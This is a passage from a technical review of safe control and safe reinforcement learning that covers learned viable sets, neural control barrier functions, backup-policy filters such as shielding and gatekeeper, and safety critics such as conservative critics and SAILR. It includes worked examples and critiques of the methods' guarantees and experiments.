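Linear systems allow much stronger results, because a few samples determine how the system behaves everywhere. *Failure-Aware Iterative Learning of State-Control Invariant Sets* (Amine, Kokolakis and colleagues, 2026) uses this in an algorithm called FAIL, which learns the entire viable set of a system x' = Ax + Bu with state x, action u, and unknown matrices A and B. The limits on states and actions must be linear inequalities known in advance. State-control invariance, which the paper presents as a new concept, has the same definition as a control constraint in the 2021 paper by Massiani and colleagues.

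FAIL starts with the set P of all pairs within the given limits, which includes every viable pair and many unviable ones. A controller then takes actions from P until the state leaves the set of states for which P still permits an action. At that point the state has violated at least one inequality of the form h·x ≤ g, where h is a known vector and g a known number. The pairs that satisfy this inequality at the next step are those with

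h·(Ax + Bu) ≤ g.

This is a linear inequality in (x, u) with unknown coefficients. Since h·x' is known for every recorded step, the learner can solve a system of linear equations for the coefficients. It needs as many linearly independent samples as the combined number of state and action dimensions. FAIL adds the resulting inequality to P and repeats the process.

In the one-dimensional example, an agent might start at s = 0.3, take action 0 and reach 0.6, then take action 0.1 and reach 1.3, which violates s ≤ 1. If the unknown inequality is c₁s + c₂a ≤ 1, the two steps give 0.3c₁ = 0.6 and 0.6c₁ + 0.1c₂ = 1.3, so c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 1. FAIL then adds 2s + a ≤ 1, which forbids every state-action pair that would break the limit, whereas the table in the earlier example needed a separate failure for each pair.

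Amine and colleagues prove that P never loses a viable pair, so FAIL makes no false prohibitions and avoids the weakness of greedy exploration. They also state that P equals the viable set after a finite number of updates if the controller keeps failing, the samples are varied enough and each update adds a new inequality.

The example is a linear system for which that last result does not hold. FAIL's updates lower the limit on s through the same sequence as the grid method (1, 0.75, 0.625 and so on), which never reaches 0.5. The proof assumes that a finite number of these inequalities can describe the viable set, but here no finite number is enough. If FAIL stops early, P still permits critical pairs just beyond the edge, and a filter that pushes the system to that edge will eventually fail. A safety margin would solve this but would cause some false prohibitions.

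Amine and colleagues tested FAIL on a simulated object whose acceleration the controller sets. The limits were 15 for the position, 10 for the velocity and 5 for the action, in either direction. Two runs used constant actions of −5 and 5, and the rest used random permitted actions. FAIL learned eight inequalities from six failing runs. Together with the six original limits, these describe the viable set, and they exactly matched the set computed from the true dynamics. The researchers then checked the result with 1,200 random runs, none of which left the set.

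FAIL works with any controller that fails often enough, so it does not need a particular nominal policy. If the controller is the nominal policy, however, the algorithm becomes a greedy learner with perfect generalisation and would stop learning as soon as that policy stopped failing. With π(s) = −s, which needs no constraint in the example, it would learn nothing because the state never moves.

Most of the failures in the test were avoidable. The samples that determine one inequality also determine A and B, and they can all come from safe steps. In the example, the steps from 0.1 to 0.2 with action 0 and from 0.2 to 0.5 with action 0.1 are enough to determine that s' = 2s + a. The standard algorithm for known dynamics can then compute the viable set without any failures, and in the test it took 0.26 seconds. The eight inequalities in the test have 24 unknowns in total, while the full dynamics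 have six. Amine and colleagues compare the dynamics with a single inequality, which has three. Learning the dynamics first can also be applied to nonlinear systems, for which Eisele and colleagues use a learned model that estimates its own uncertainty.

The exact match also depends on linear dynamics and noise-free measurements. Amine and colleagues leave random noise to future work. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) reports checking two learned safe sets for robot control at 100,000 states sampled close to the boundary, where errors are most likely. At almost 1% of these states, the set did not meet the condition for keeping the system inside it.

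## Constraints that assume a fallback policy takes over

A constraint can also depend on a second policy, the fallback policy. Such a constraint permits an action only if the fallback policy would keep the system safe from the next state onward. This is stricter than viability, which requires only that some policy could keep the system safe.

*How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) shows how to learn such a constraint with a neural network. It calls the policy that defines the constraint the "nominal policy", while *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2024) calls it the "design policy". Here it is the fallback policy, φ, and π is still the policy whose actions the filter checks. The calculations for the examples are again unpublished unless a source is named.

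### A weak fallback policy

In the example s' = 2s + a, let φ be the policy a = −s with |a| capped at 0.25, half the available maximum. This policy holds the state still when |s| ≤ 0.25, but beyond that it is too weak to keep the state from drifting away from zero. From s = 0.3, the state moves to 0.35, 0.45, 0.65 and then 1.05, which is a failure. The safe set of φ is therefore |s| ≤ 0.25, which is half as wide as the viability kernel.

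The resulting constraint permits the pairs (s, a) with |2s + a| ≤ 0.25. It is a control constraint because each pair leads to a state where φ again gives a permitted action. Its filter is therefore safe with every nominal policy, as long as the system starts in the safe set of φ. For example, if π(s) = 0 and the system starts at 0.1, the state first moves to 0.2. The filter then replaces the action 0 with −0.15, and the state moves to 0.25 and stays there.

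The action 0 at s = 0.2 is viable, since it leads to 0.4. The constraint forbids it because φ could not recover from 0.4, although a stronger policy could. This constraint's only errors are false prohibitions, but it still isn't admissible for π(s) = 0, because it forbids many of the best viable actions.

A filter can apply such a constraint without learning anything. Schoellig and colleagues describe model predictive shielding, which simulates the fallback policy from the next state and switches to it immediately if the simulated trajectory does not stay safe. A barrier function replaces the simulation with a number the filter can look up.

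### Control barrier functions

Barrier functions are usually defined in continuous time, with dynamics ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a. Here f(s) is the drift of the state without any action, and g(s) determines how the action changes it. A control barrier function is a smooth function B of the state that meets two conditions:

- B(s) > 0 at every failure state;
- wherever B(s) ≤ 0, some available action a satisfies ∇B(s)·(f(s) + g(s)a) ≤ −α(B(s)).

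The left side of the inequality is the rate at which B changes. As in the discrete-time version, α limits how fast the state may approach the boundary. It is increasing and passes through zero, for example α(r) = r, so B may rise while it is negative but not once it reaches zero. A controller that always satisfies the inequality therefore keeps the system in the set where B ≤ 0. (So and colleagues give B the opposite sign to the barrier functions of Schoellig and colleagues.)

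Since the inequality is linear in a, finding the permitted action nearest to π(s) is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly while the machine is moving.

Finding B is harder. For example, suppose a cart has position p, velocity v and an acceleration a that can be anything from −1 to 1, and it fails if it passes a wall at p = 0, so that p > 0. As So and colleagues point out, an obvious candidate, a speed limit proportional to the distance from the wall (B = v + cp), is valid only for c = 0, which forbids all movement towards the wall. With c = 1, it allows a speed of 8 at a distance of 8, but the cart needs a distance of 32 to stop from that speed.

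A function with an empty safe set can satisfy both conditions, so researchers training a network to satisfy them often also require that B ≤ 0 on a set of states they believe to be safe. If that set is too large, no valid function exists, and if it is too small, the filter may be far too restrictive. Learning the value of a policy instead, as So and colleagues do, avoids having to choose the set.

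### The worst future violation is a barrier function

Let h(s) be a function that is positive exactly at the failure states, such as h = p for the cart. So and colleagues define the value of φ as the worst violation it will ever allow:

V(s) = sup h(s_t) over all times t ≥ 0, starting from s and following φ.

The supremum is the largest value h reaches, or the limit it approaches if it never reaches a maximum. V(s) ≤ 0 exactly when φ keeps the system safe when it starts from s. If φ brakes at full strength, a cart moving towards the wall gets as far as p + v²/2, so V = p + v²/2.

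Their Theorem 1 states that V is a control barrier function for any policy φ and any α. The proof is short:

- The worst violation over all times includes the present one, so V(s) ≥ h(s). V is therefore positive at every failure state.
- As the system follows φ, the future that remains is always part of the original future, so its worst violation cannot be larger. V therefore never rises under φ. Where V(s) ≤ 0, the right side −α(V(s)) is at least zero, so the action φ(s) satisfies the inequality.

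For the cart with α(r) = r, the inequality is v(1 + a) ≤ −V. At speed 1 and a distance of 2 from the wall, V is −1.5 and the filter permits accelerations up to 0.5. At a distance of 1, the cart has to use at least half its braking strength, and at 0.5 it has to brake fully. The filter requires the fallback policy's action only at the edge of the safe set.

The proof treats V as differentiable, but for some fallback policies V is not even continuous. With h = |s| − 1, the weak fallback policy holds the state at s = 0.25, so its value there is −0.75, but just beyond 0.25 the value is positive. The continuous-time system ds/dt = s + a, with the same limits, has the same safe sets and the same jump. At s = 0.25, the inequality with α(r) = r permits every available action, including those that push the state out of the safe set, because the gradient does not reflect the jump. Wang and colleagues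 note that even the value of the best safety policy can be discontinuous over an infinite horizon. A discrete-time filter that checks the sign of V at the next state does not have this problem. For the cart, V reaches zero smoothly, because a cart that starts at the edge of the safe set only just touches the wall.

Theorem 2 shows that, for any nominal policy π, the filter built on V keeps the system safe when it starts in any state from which the fallback policy φ would keep it safe. This holds because the safe set of φ is the set where V ≤ 0, and a filter built on a barrier function such as V keeps the system in that set. A designer can therefore use a cautious controller, such as an emergency brake, to protect a more aggressive one without making the aggressive controller behave like the cautious one.

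The theorem guarantees safety only within the safe set of φ, so a poor fallback policy can make the filter very restrictive. If φ is the best possible safety policy, its safe set is the whole kernel, and V is the function that grid-based Hamilton-Jacobi reachability methods compute. Evaluating a given policy is easier than finding the best one, because it requires no search over actions.

### Learning the value, and why training uses a discount

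To collect data, So and colleagues run φ from many starting states for a time T. For each run they store the starting state s₀, the largest value of h along the way, and the final state s_T. The value satisfies

V(s₀) = max{largest h during the run, V(s_T)},

so they train a network V̂ to minimise the squared difference between V̂(s₀) and the right side, with V̂(s_T) in place of V(s_T). The runs can be short because V̂(s_T) accounts for everything after them. Nobody has to label states as safe.

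This equation has false solutions. If V̂ equals the same large number everywhere, both sides agree and the loss is zero, but the network then marks every state as unsafe. So and colleagues therefore train with a discounted value,

V_λ(s₀) = sup over t of { ∫₀ᵗ λe^(−λr) h(s_r) dr + e^(−λt) h(s_t) }.

For each t, the expression in braces is a weighted average of h up to time t, and a larger λ puts less weight on the distant future. At λ = 0 it is h(s_t), which gives the original V. When λ is above zero, a large constant no longer solves the corresponding equation, because the average includes the actual values of h along the run.

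Discounting can cause false permissions because an average of h can never exceed its maximum. Suppose h is −1 for ten seconds and then 0.5 forever, so the true value is 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the discounted value is about −0.45, which wrongly marks the state as safe. With λ = 0.01, it is about 0.36. Because the discounted value does not satisfy the barrier condition, So and colleagues start with a small λ and reduce it to zero during training.

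### Improving the fallback policy

The filtered controller may be safe from more states than φ, because outside the safe set it can still choose actions that reduce V. Therefore, So and colleagues make the filtered controller the new fallback policy, learn its value and repeat. This follows the pattern of policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

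With the weak fallback policy, the safe set can grow over successive rounds. Suppose the new policy copies φ where |s| ≤ 0.25 and otherwise takes the action that brings the state closest to this set. From s = 0.375, the strongest push moves the state to exactly 0.25. If each round allows one such step before the previous fallback policy takes over, the first round extends the safe set to |s| ≤ 0.375. The next two extend it to 0.4375 and 0.46875, and each round halves the remaining distance to 0.5.

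If the new policy follows the same rule at every step, one round is enough. From 0.49, it takes the state through 0.48, 0.46, 0.42 and 0.34 to 0.18, which is inside the old safe set. It returns every state below 0.5 to that set and holds the state at 0.5. The speed of improvement therefore depends on how well V̂ ranks the states outside the current safe set, where the filter's guarantee does not apply.

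In *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) prove that a related method never shrinks the safe set and converges to the whole kernel for deterministic systems with finitely many states and actions. One of the functions they use in place of V is γᴺ, where γ is below 1 and N is the number of steps until the current policy fails. The function is zero if the policy never fails. At each unsafe state, the new policy takes the action that minimizes this function at the next state, so it enters the old safe set whenever it can reach it in one step. Each round therefore adds at least the states one step away from the old safe set, which gives the sequence above in the example.

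The convergence proof relies on γ being below 1. For the undiscounted worst violation, So and colleagues have no such proof, but the method converged within a few rounds in their experiments.

### Experiments with learned policy values

So et al. compared their filter with five others. Two used neural barrier functions trained to satisfy the barrier conditions, and a third used a handcrafted candidate barrier function that ignored action limits. The fourth planned a safe trajectory at every step, without a known safe set for the trajectory to end in. The fifth used sum-of-squares optimisation, which searches for polynomial barrier functions and requires polynomial dynamics.

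The first test was a double integrator, an object whose acceleration the controller sets, with limits on its position. All the methods protected some region, but only the learned policy value was both as safe and as permissive as possible. Policy iteration needed two rounds to cover almost the entire kernel. The learned policy value had a larger advantage on a Segway that had to stay upright and within a stretch of floor. Both tests used a nominal policy that applied no control, unlike the policy in the training runs.

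The third system was a simulated F-16 fighter jet with 16 state variables and three controls. The nominal policy was adversarial and commanded the jet to dive nose-first into the ground. So and colleagues plotted a two-dimensional slice of the state space, in which their filter kept the jet within its altitude limits from a much larger region of starting states than the other methods did.

Policy iteration mattered most for two simulated quadcopters, with 12 state variables and four controls in total. They had to stay within radio range of each other and avoid an obstacle that could fly faster than they could. The initial fallback policy flew them in circles and ignored every constraint. Two rounds of policy iteration brought the share of unsafe starting states close to zero, 90% lower than with the next best method.

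So and colleagues also flew two real drones with Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, as the obstacle. The filter kept the drones from colliding with Spot while they stayed in range. So and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran, so the flights demonstrate the filter but don't provide a success rate.

The comparison may favour their method somewhat, because they gave one of the neural baselines only a set around the resting point as its known safe states. By their own argument, too small a set often makes the learned safe region too small. The results still show that learning from a policy's runs can find a large safe set without anyone specifying one first.

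### Needless interventions and later switching

A filter based on what the fallback policy would do can reject a safe nominal policy. Suppose the state is 0.4 and the nominal policy pushes towards zero at full strength, so the next two states would be 0.3 and 0.1. Model predictive shielding with the weak fallback policy φ rejects the first action because φ cannot recover from 0.3. It applies φ instead, which takes the state to 0.55, where failure is unavoidable. Shielding does not guarantee safety from 0.4, but here its intervention causes the failure.

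*Backup-Based Safety Filters* compares shielding with gatekeeper, which also considers switching to the fallback policy later. Gatekeeper simulates the nominal policy for various lengths of time, followed by the fallback policy, and lets the nominal policy continue if any of these trajectories is safe. At 0.4, it would accept taking two nominal steps and then following φ from 0.1. The gatekeeper constraint therefore depends on both policies, and a better nominal policy makes it more permissive.

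In one of the paper's simulations, a robot had to travel along a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it. The fallback policy moved the robot into a side pocket. Gatekeeper left the nominal action unchanged on 87.5% of steps, compared with 55.3% for shielding and 28.8% for a barrier function built from simulations of the fallback policy. The robot reached the goal only with gatekeeper, while the other two methods kept sending it back to the pocket. Gatekeeper's advantage disappears if its simulations of the nominal policy are too short.

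### Where the value has to be accurate

Safety depends mainly on V̂ at its zero level. Wang and colleagues give the general result for a smooth function whose gradient is nonzero on the boundary of its safe set. The system can stay in the set forever if and only if, at every boundary point, some available action keeps the function from crossing zero. This condition depends only on the boundary's position and the gradient there. Errors deeper inside the set mostly change how early the filter intervenes, though they can also leave the filter with no permitted action. Errors at clearly unsafe states matter mainly for policy iteration.

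According to *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023), it is often possible to construct functions that avoid the failure set but do not satisfy the boundary condition. If a learned function has this flaw, a filter built on it can let the system reach a state where no available action keeps it inside the safe set.

A small error in the value can come with a much larger error in its gradient. If V̂ is too low by 0.02 everywhere, the cart goes at most 0.02 past the wall. Knoedler and colleagues show that the gradient is less reliable when the value comes from a simulation with fixed time steps. Suppose the braking cart has speed 1.3 and the simulation records its position every 0.5 seconds. The highest recorded position is 0.02 below the true peak, but it occurs at 1.5 seconds instead of 1.3, which makes the gradient with respect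 to speed 1.5 instead of 1.3. Where V̂ = 0, the filter then allows braking at 0.87 of full strength, although full braking is necessary. At speed 1.2, the gradient is too small, and the filter requires braking at 1.2 times full strength, which is impossible. Fitting a smooth curve through the recorded values removes the error in this case.

*Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) derives a seemingly generous tolerance for errors in the learned value. With an ordinary reward of 1 for each step without failure and a discount factor of 0.99, the value of the best policy is 100 at viable states. If every other state leads to failure within ten steps whatever the controller does, the value there is at most about 9.6. The paper's condition then allows errors of up to about 45.

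This tolerance applies to the size of the value, not to the location of the boundary. In the example, the true value falls from 100 at s = 0.5 to about 11 at s = 0.5001, and the network's output has to cross its threshold between these two states. The assumption of a fixed number of steps also fails there, because states can survive for longer and longer as they get closer to the kernel.

A policy can perform well even when its value function is a poor constraint. One network that Tan and colleagues trained to balance a pole on a cart kept it up for 493 of 500 steps on average. When they used the same network to filter random actions, the pole stayed up for only about nine steps. The network satisfied the barrier conditions at 48% of the sampled states. The best network satisfied them at nearly all sampled states, but filtering with it still did not prevent every failure.

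For this reason, So and colleagues make no safety claim for an unverified network. Theorem 1 applies to the exact value of φ, not to V̂. Verification would have to confirm the barrier condition over the whole safe set, using either tools that prove properties of neural networks or statistical bounds from samples.

Their method also needs an accurate model of the dynamics. Knoedler and colleagues tested the effect of model errors on a small quadcopter, using a filter that simulates the fallback policy during flight instead of learning its value. They modelled the quadcopter as a double integrator and flew it along six random trajectories past an obstacle. When the filter used this model without accounting for errors, the quadcopter collided every time. When the filter simulated 64 possible disturbances at each step and used the worst result, the quadcopter never collided. Sampling cannot cover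 every disturbance, so this improves safety but does not guarantee it.

These simulations must also run long enough to include the failures that matter. In a simulated Segway test, a horizon of 5 seconds overestimated the safe set and led to failures, while 10 seconds gave almost the same set as 30. The required horizon depends on the fallback policy. If the policy brings the system to rest within a known time, simulating a little beyond that time is enough.

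## Safety critics and rules for intervention

So and colleagues learn the value of a fallback policy from simulated runs, which requires an accurate model of the dynamics. Reinforcement learning can estimate a similar value from recorded transitions, without a model. The result is a safety critic, a learned function of state and action that predicts future failure under a particular policy. The methods below differ in their choice of that policy. The calculations for the example s' = 2s + a are again unpublished.

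### Learning the probability of failure

Let φ be the policy that the system follows after the current action. The critic for φ satisfies the Bellman equation

Q(s, a) = γ · E[1 if s' is a failure, and Q(s', φ(s')) otherwise],

where E is the average over the possible next states. If γ were 1, Q would be the probability of ever failing. With γ below 1, later failures count for less, and in a deterministic system Q is the γᴺ of Yang and colleagues, where N is the number of steps until failure. As with the worst violation, training needs the discount to rule out false solutions.

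The learner needs only a list of transitions, each recording a state, an action, the next state and whether that next state was a failure. For each transition, it computes the right side of the equation using its current estimate of Q and moves Q(s, a) towards the result. Any policy may have produced the transitions, because φ is used only to choose the action at s'.

The simplest filter permits an action if Q(s, a) is at most a threshold ε. Because Q is discounted, this threshold also sets a horizon. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the filter permits an action that leads to certain failure if the failure is at least 230 steps away.

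### One threshold, two policies

Suppose φ is the policy a = −s, capped at the action limits. It keeps the system where it is from any state in the kernel and fails from every state outside. With the threshold above, its critic permits the viable set and a narrow band of pairs just outside it, from which failure takes at least 230 steps.

Now suppose φ is the policy a = 0. The state doubles at every step, so almost every starting state leads to failure within the horizon. The critic then permits only actions that bring the state almost exactly to zero. If |s| is above 0.25, no available action does this, so half of the kernel has no permitted action.

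Each critic is correct about its own policy, but its ratings can be wrong if the system then follows a different one. The first critic rates the pair (0.25, 0) as perfectly safe. This pair leads to s = 0.5, and the system fails if it continues with a = 0. A filter can still prevent the failure at s = 0.5, but only if it can select −0.5, the one viable action. A critic for a fallback policy therefore protects the system only if the filter can switch to that policy or to another action that is just as safe.

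### Conservative Safety Critics

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, use a critic to reduce failures while a policy is learning its task. They assume only a signal that reports each failure when it happens, with no model, fallback policy or prior knowledge of the failure set. Since the agent has to fail a few times to learn what failure is, they aim to keep the probability of failure per episode below a limit χ.

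Their critic refers to π, the current version of the policy in training, as it would behave without the filter. Early in training, such a critic may rate dangerous actions as safe, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues train it to overestimate risk. Each update minimises

α(E[Q(s, a)] − E[Q(s, b)]) + ½ E[(Q(s, a) − y)²],

where (s, a) is a recorded pair, b is an action that π would take at the same state, and y is the right side of the Bellman equation for π. The squared term is ordinary critic training. The first term lowers the estimates for recorded actions and raises them for the actions that π would take now. It comes from conservative Q-learning, which uses the opposite sign to avoid overestimating rewards when learning from a fixed set of data.

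The overestimate holds on average over the actions of π, not for each action. If the critic could represent any function, one update would give

Q(s, a) = y + α(π(a|s)/d(a|s) − 1),

where d(a|s) is the share of action a in the data for state s. Suppose π chooses between two actions with probabilities 40% and 60%, while the data contain them in shares of 20% and 80%. With α = 0.5, the value in the experiments, the update raises the first estimate by 0.5 and lowers the second by 0.125. The average under π rises by 0.125, but the second action now looks safer than it is. If that action is unviable, the lower estimate can turn into a false permission.

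The agent chooses an action by sampling from π until it draws one with an estimate of at most ε. If none of 100 sampled actions meets this threshold, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The threshold is ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V̂), where V̂ is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03, ε is at most 0.0003. If V̂ exceeds χ, ε is negative and no action with a non-negative estimate can meet the threshold.

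Drawing again from π can fail even with a perfect constraint. Suppose s = 0.4 and π proposes 0 plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The viable actions are those up to −0.3, three standard deviations away, so 100 draws have only about a 13% chance of including one. Small errors also matter more when viable proposals are this rare. If the critic wrongly permits one in a thousand of the unviable proposals, about 43% of the draws that pass are unviable. With this filter, how much an error matters depends on how often π proposes the action, not on how close the action is to a nominal one.

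### The bound on failures and the 2020 results

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also limit how much each update can change the policy, which lets them bound the failure probability of the new policy. With high probability,

V_new ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)·γ·M/(1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the sampling error in V̂, and δ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence allowed between successive policies. The advantage of an action is its risk minus the average risk of the old policy's actions at the same state. Δ is the average overestimate of the advantage, and M is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average advantage of the new policy's actions.

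The bound is of little use at the settings of the experiments. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400M. Without an overestimate, M would have to be below 0.0007 for the bound to fall below 1. In the worst case, M = 2, the overestimate Δ would have to exceed 28 to keep V_new below χ, but it cannot exceed 2 because it is the difference between two advantages that each lie between −1 and 1. The proof also assumes that every executed action passes the threshold. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the limit of 100 draws breaks this assumption early in training.

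Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks: a point robot and a car that had to avoid traps, a robot arm that had to push a block without toppling it, the same arm keeping a block inside a boundary, and a four-legged robot that had to walk without falling. Compared with earlier methods for safe exploration, it reduced failure rates by up to 50% and achieved similar or higher task rewards. Stricter limits led to fewer failures but slower learning. Quite a few failures occurred even with χ = 0, which they attribute to the critic's errors early in training.

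Performance was nearly the same for values of α, the weight on the overestimate, from 0.05 to 5, which suggests that the overestimate was not the main reason for the improvement. Labelled data had a clearer benefit. In the car task, starting with 1,000 transitions labelled as safe or unsafe reduced failures considerably.

### Comparing an action with the fallback policy

A threshold on Q causes trouble in states where the fallback policy itself would fail, because the filter may then block every action, including those that would save the system. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, avoid this with a relative rule. Their method, SAILR, intervenes only if

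Q(s, a) − Q(s, φ) > η,

where Q(s, φ) is the estimated risk of following the fallback policy φ from s onwards, and η is a tolerance. The left side is the advantage of the action relative to φ. When it exceeds η, the action of φ replaces the proposed one.

At s = 0.4, the weak fallback policy from the previous section fails after three steps, so its risk is 0.99³ ≈ 0.970. A full-strength push towards zero delays failure by two steps, so its risk is 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951. A risk threshold of 0.1 blocks the push and, like model predictive shielding, causes a failure that the nominal policy would have avoided. SAILR permits the push because the push has a negative advantage. With η = 0, SAILR still blocks the action 0 at s = 0.4, because its risk of 0.99² ≈ 0.980 is higher than the fallback policy's.

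If φ is the best possible safety policy and the dynamics are deterministic, then Q(s, φ) = 0 at every state in the kernel. SAILR with η = 0 then permits exactly the viable actions at those states. Wagener and colleagues prove more generally that, among the rules that are as safe as possible, the one using this critic gives the learner the most room to explore.

SAILR is also sensitive to different errors than the nearest-action filter. If π is a fixed policy, SAILR's decision at s depends only on the estimates for π(s) and for φ's action. With π(s) = 0 and s = 0.4, an error at the action 0.2 has no effect, although 0.2 is in the critical set of the nearest-action filter. However, every intervention applies φ's whole action, even if a much smaller correction would be enough. While π is still learning, it also proposes many different actions, so the critic has to be accurate for more of them.

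### Admissible intervention rules

In practice, Q is an estimate. Wagener and colleagues call an intervention rule σ-admissible if, for every state outside the failure set and every action,

- Q(s, a) lies between 0 and γ;
- Q(s, a) + σ is at least the right side of the Bellman equation for φ, computed with the same estimate Q.

The rule is called admissible when σ = 0, a usage unrelated to the admissible constraints of Massiani and colleagues. The second condition limits how much the estimated risk can rise in one step. It implies that the true risk under φ is at most Q(s, a) + σ/(1 − γ).

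The exact critic of any fallback policy is admissible. A designer can also combine several rules by taking the lowest of their estimates and using the policy that minimises it. Planning k steps ahead and then applying an existing σ-admissible estimate reduces σ to γᵏσ. If a network approximates an admissible estimate to within Δ everywhere, the resulting rule is σ-admissible with σ = (1 + γ)Δ.

An estimate can overstate risk without making this rule stricter. The constant estimate Q = γ satisfies both conditions with σ = 0, but it gives every action an advantage of zero, so the filter never intervenes. The safety guarantee still holds, but it includes the estimated risk at the starting states, which is γ, so it is almost vacuous. A useful estimate must be low at the starting states and rank actions correctly in the states the system visits.

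### A training problem without constraints

SAILR also aims to produce a policy that is safe without the filter. To do this, Wagener and colleagues construct a surrogate problem with the same dynamics and rewards, except that a blocked action ends the episode and earns a penalty, such as −1. On the real system, the fallback policy takes over when an action is blocked, but the learner's data end there, with the penalty included. The surrogate problem has no separate safety constraint, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it.

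This works only if every state has at least one action the filter permits. SAILR's rule guarantees this for η ≥ 0, because the action with the lowest estimated risk is never riskier than φ. The best policy for the surrogate problem then never triggers an intervention.

If some state has no permitted action, the best policy may still lead there. Suppose one route earns a reward of 1 and then leads to such a state, while the other route earns nothing. With a penalty of −1 and a discount factor γ < 1, the first route is worth 1 − γ > 0, so the best policy takes it. A large enough penalty would change this, but if the blocked state comes T steps later, discounting multiplies the penalty by γᵀ, so no fixed penalty is large enough for every problem.

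### The guarantee and the accuracy it needs

Suppose the rule is σ-admissible, the penalty is −1, and the learned policy's total reward in the surrogate problem is within κ of the best possible. Without the filter, this policy then satisfies

risk ≤ Q(start, φ) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + κ.

The risk is the discounted probability of failure, and Q(start, φ) is the estimated risk of following φ from the starting states. During training, the filtered policy satisfies the same bound without κ.

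The bound for the filtered policy comes from tracking the estimated risk along a run. Under σ-admissibility, the estimate can rise by at most σ at each step if the system follows φ. An action that the filter permits can add at most η to this. The discounted sum of these increases is at most (σ + η)/(1 − γ). Without the filter, the policy can also fail by taking an action that the filter would have blocked. The probability of this is at most κ, because every blocked action incurs a penalty of 1 in the surrogate problem.

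A second bound covers performance. Compared with any other policy π*, the learned policy loses at most 2P/(1 − γ) + κ in total reward, where P is the discounted probability that π* would trigger an intervention. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the total reward is at most 100, and P = 0.1 allows a loss of up to 20 + κ.

The safety bound requires a very accurate critic. Suppose φ is perfectly safe from the start, η = 0 and γ = 0.99. To guarantee a risk of at most 5% during training, σ must be at most 0.0005, so a network may be wrong by only about 0.00025. The proof requires this accuracy only on average over the state-action pairs that the filtered policy visits. But the policy changes throughout training, so a designer can't know in advance which pairs those will be.

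### The 2021 tests

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. The first was a point robot that earned rewards for moving quickly around a circle of radius 5 but had to stay within 2.5 of the vertical centre line. Its fallback policy was to brake. The second was the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, which had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights.

For the point robot, one version of SAILR used a neural network fitted in advance to 10 million state-action pairs on a uniform grid. Two others simulated the fallback policy, one with the correct mass and one with half that mass. All three had fewer violations during training than the competing methods, which included a version of conservative safety critics, and performed better after training. On the half-cheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training and reached rewards comparable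 to those of the best-known constrained method, constrained policy optimization.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the advantage rule, because SAILR also had a fallback policy and either a model or a pretrained critic, while the conservative critic was designed to work without any of these. The theory also explains little of the network's success. At the tolerance used, η = 0.08, the term (σ + η)/(1 − γ) is at least 8, which gives no useful limit on a probability because probabilities cannot exceed 1. A tighter inequality in the proof still allows a risk of 89%.

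Two further results match the theory better. A simple rule for the half-cheetah that looked only one step ahead had no violations during training, but the resulting policy was consistently unsafe without the filter. Wagener and colleagues think the rule probably left some states without a permitted action. In the main tests, the critic learned from a cost that rose gradually as the robot approached the failure set. When they used a cost that was 1 at failure and 0 elsewhere, only the version with the correct mass combined safe training with high rewards. The gradual cost works like a margin, and it helped most when the model or the network was inaccurate.

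### Caution where the critic is unsure

Raising all risk estimates can also make it harder for a policy to learn. If nearly every action looks dangerous, the estimates no longer indicate how to improve the policy. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with the Uncertain Safety Critic, which is most conservative for state-action pairs that look both uncertain and unsafe.

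The uncertainty measure u(s, a) estimates how strongly a single recorded state-action pair could change the critic's parameters. It is large for pairs unlike the rest of the data. The cautious term in the loss has weight log(1 + u), which is doubled for pairs whose estimated cost is above the training batch's average. As printed, this term raises the estimate for the recorded action and lowers the estimates for random alternatives, whereas the 2020 loss lowers the estimates for recorded actions. After each update, the method also takes the most uncertain pairs and moves their estimates towards those of similar pairs with low uncertainty.

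The Bellman target uses the current training policy, so the critic evaluates that policy, as in the 2020 method. The critic guides the policy's updates through a penalty on expected cost and does not check each action before the system takes it. Its errors therefore matter mostly when they change the slope of the estimate near the policy's actions. A constant error would not change the direction of the update, but it would affect the weight of the penalty.

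Bethell and colleagues compared it with a plain critic, a conservative critic and an agent with no safety critic. The table shows the average cost per episode:

| Task | Cost limit | No critic | Plain critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 5.36 | 5.65 | 5.28 | 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 9.50 | 5.96 | 5.57 | 6.01 |
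| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 10.30 | 4.04 | 6.49 | 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5.0 | 8.19 | 3.18 | 3.91 | 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 21.82 | 0.32 | 2.71 | 0.20 |

The paper's abstract reports about 40% fewer safety violations, which matches the 37% drop in cost compared with using no critic in CarButton1. In that task, the plain and conservative critics had slightly lower costs than the new one. The new critic's average cost was within the limit in only two of the six tasks.

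Its advantage is clearer in reward, where it earned more than the plain critic in five tasks and more than the conservative critic in four, often at a similar cost. In CarButton2, for example, its average reward was 7.69, compared with 2.48 for the plain critic and 6.45 for the conservative one. The plain critic had the lowest cost there, so part of the gain came from taking more risk.

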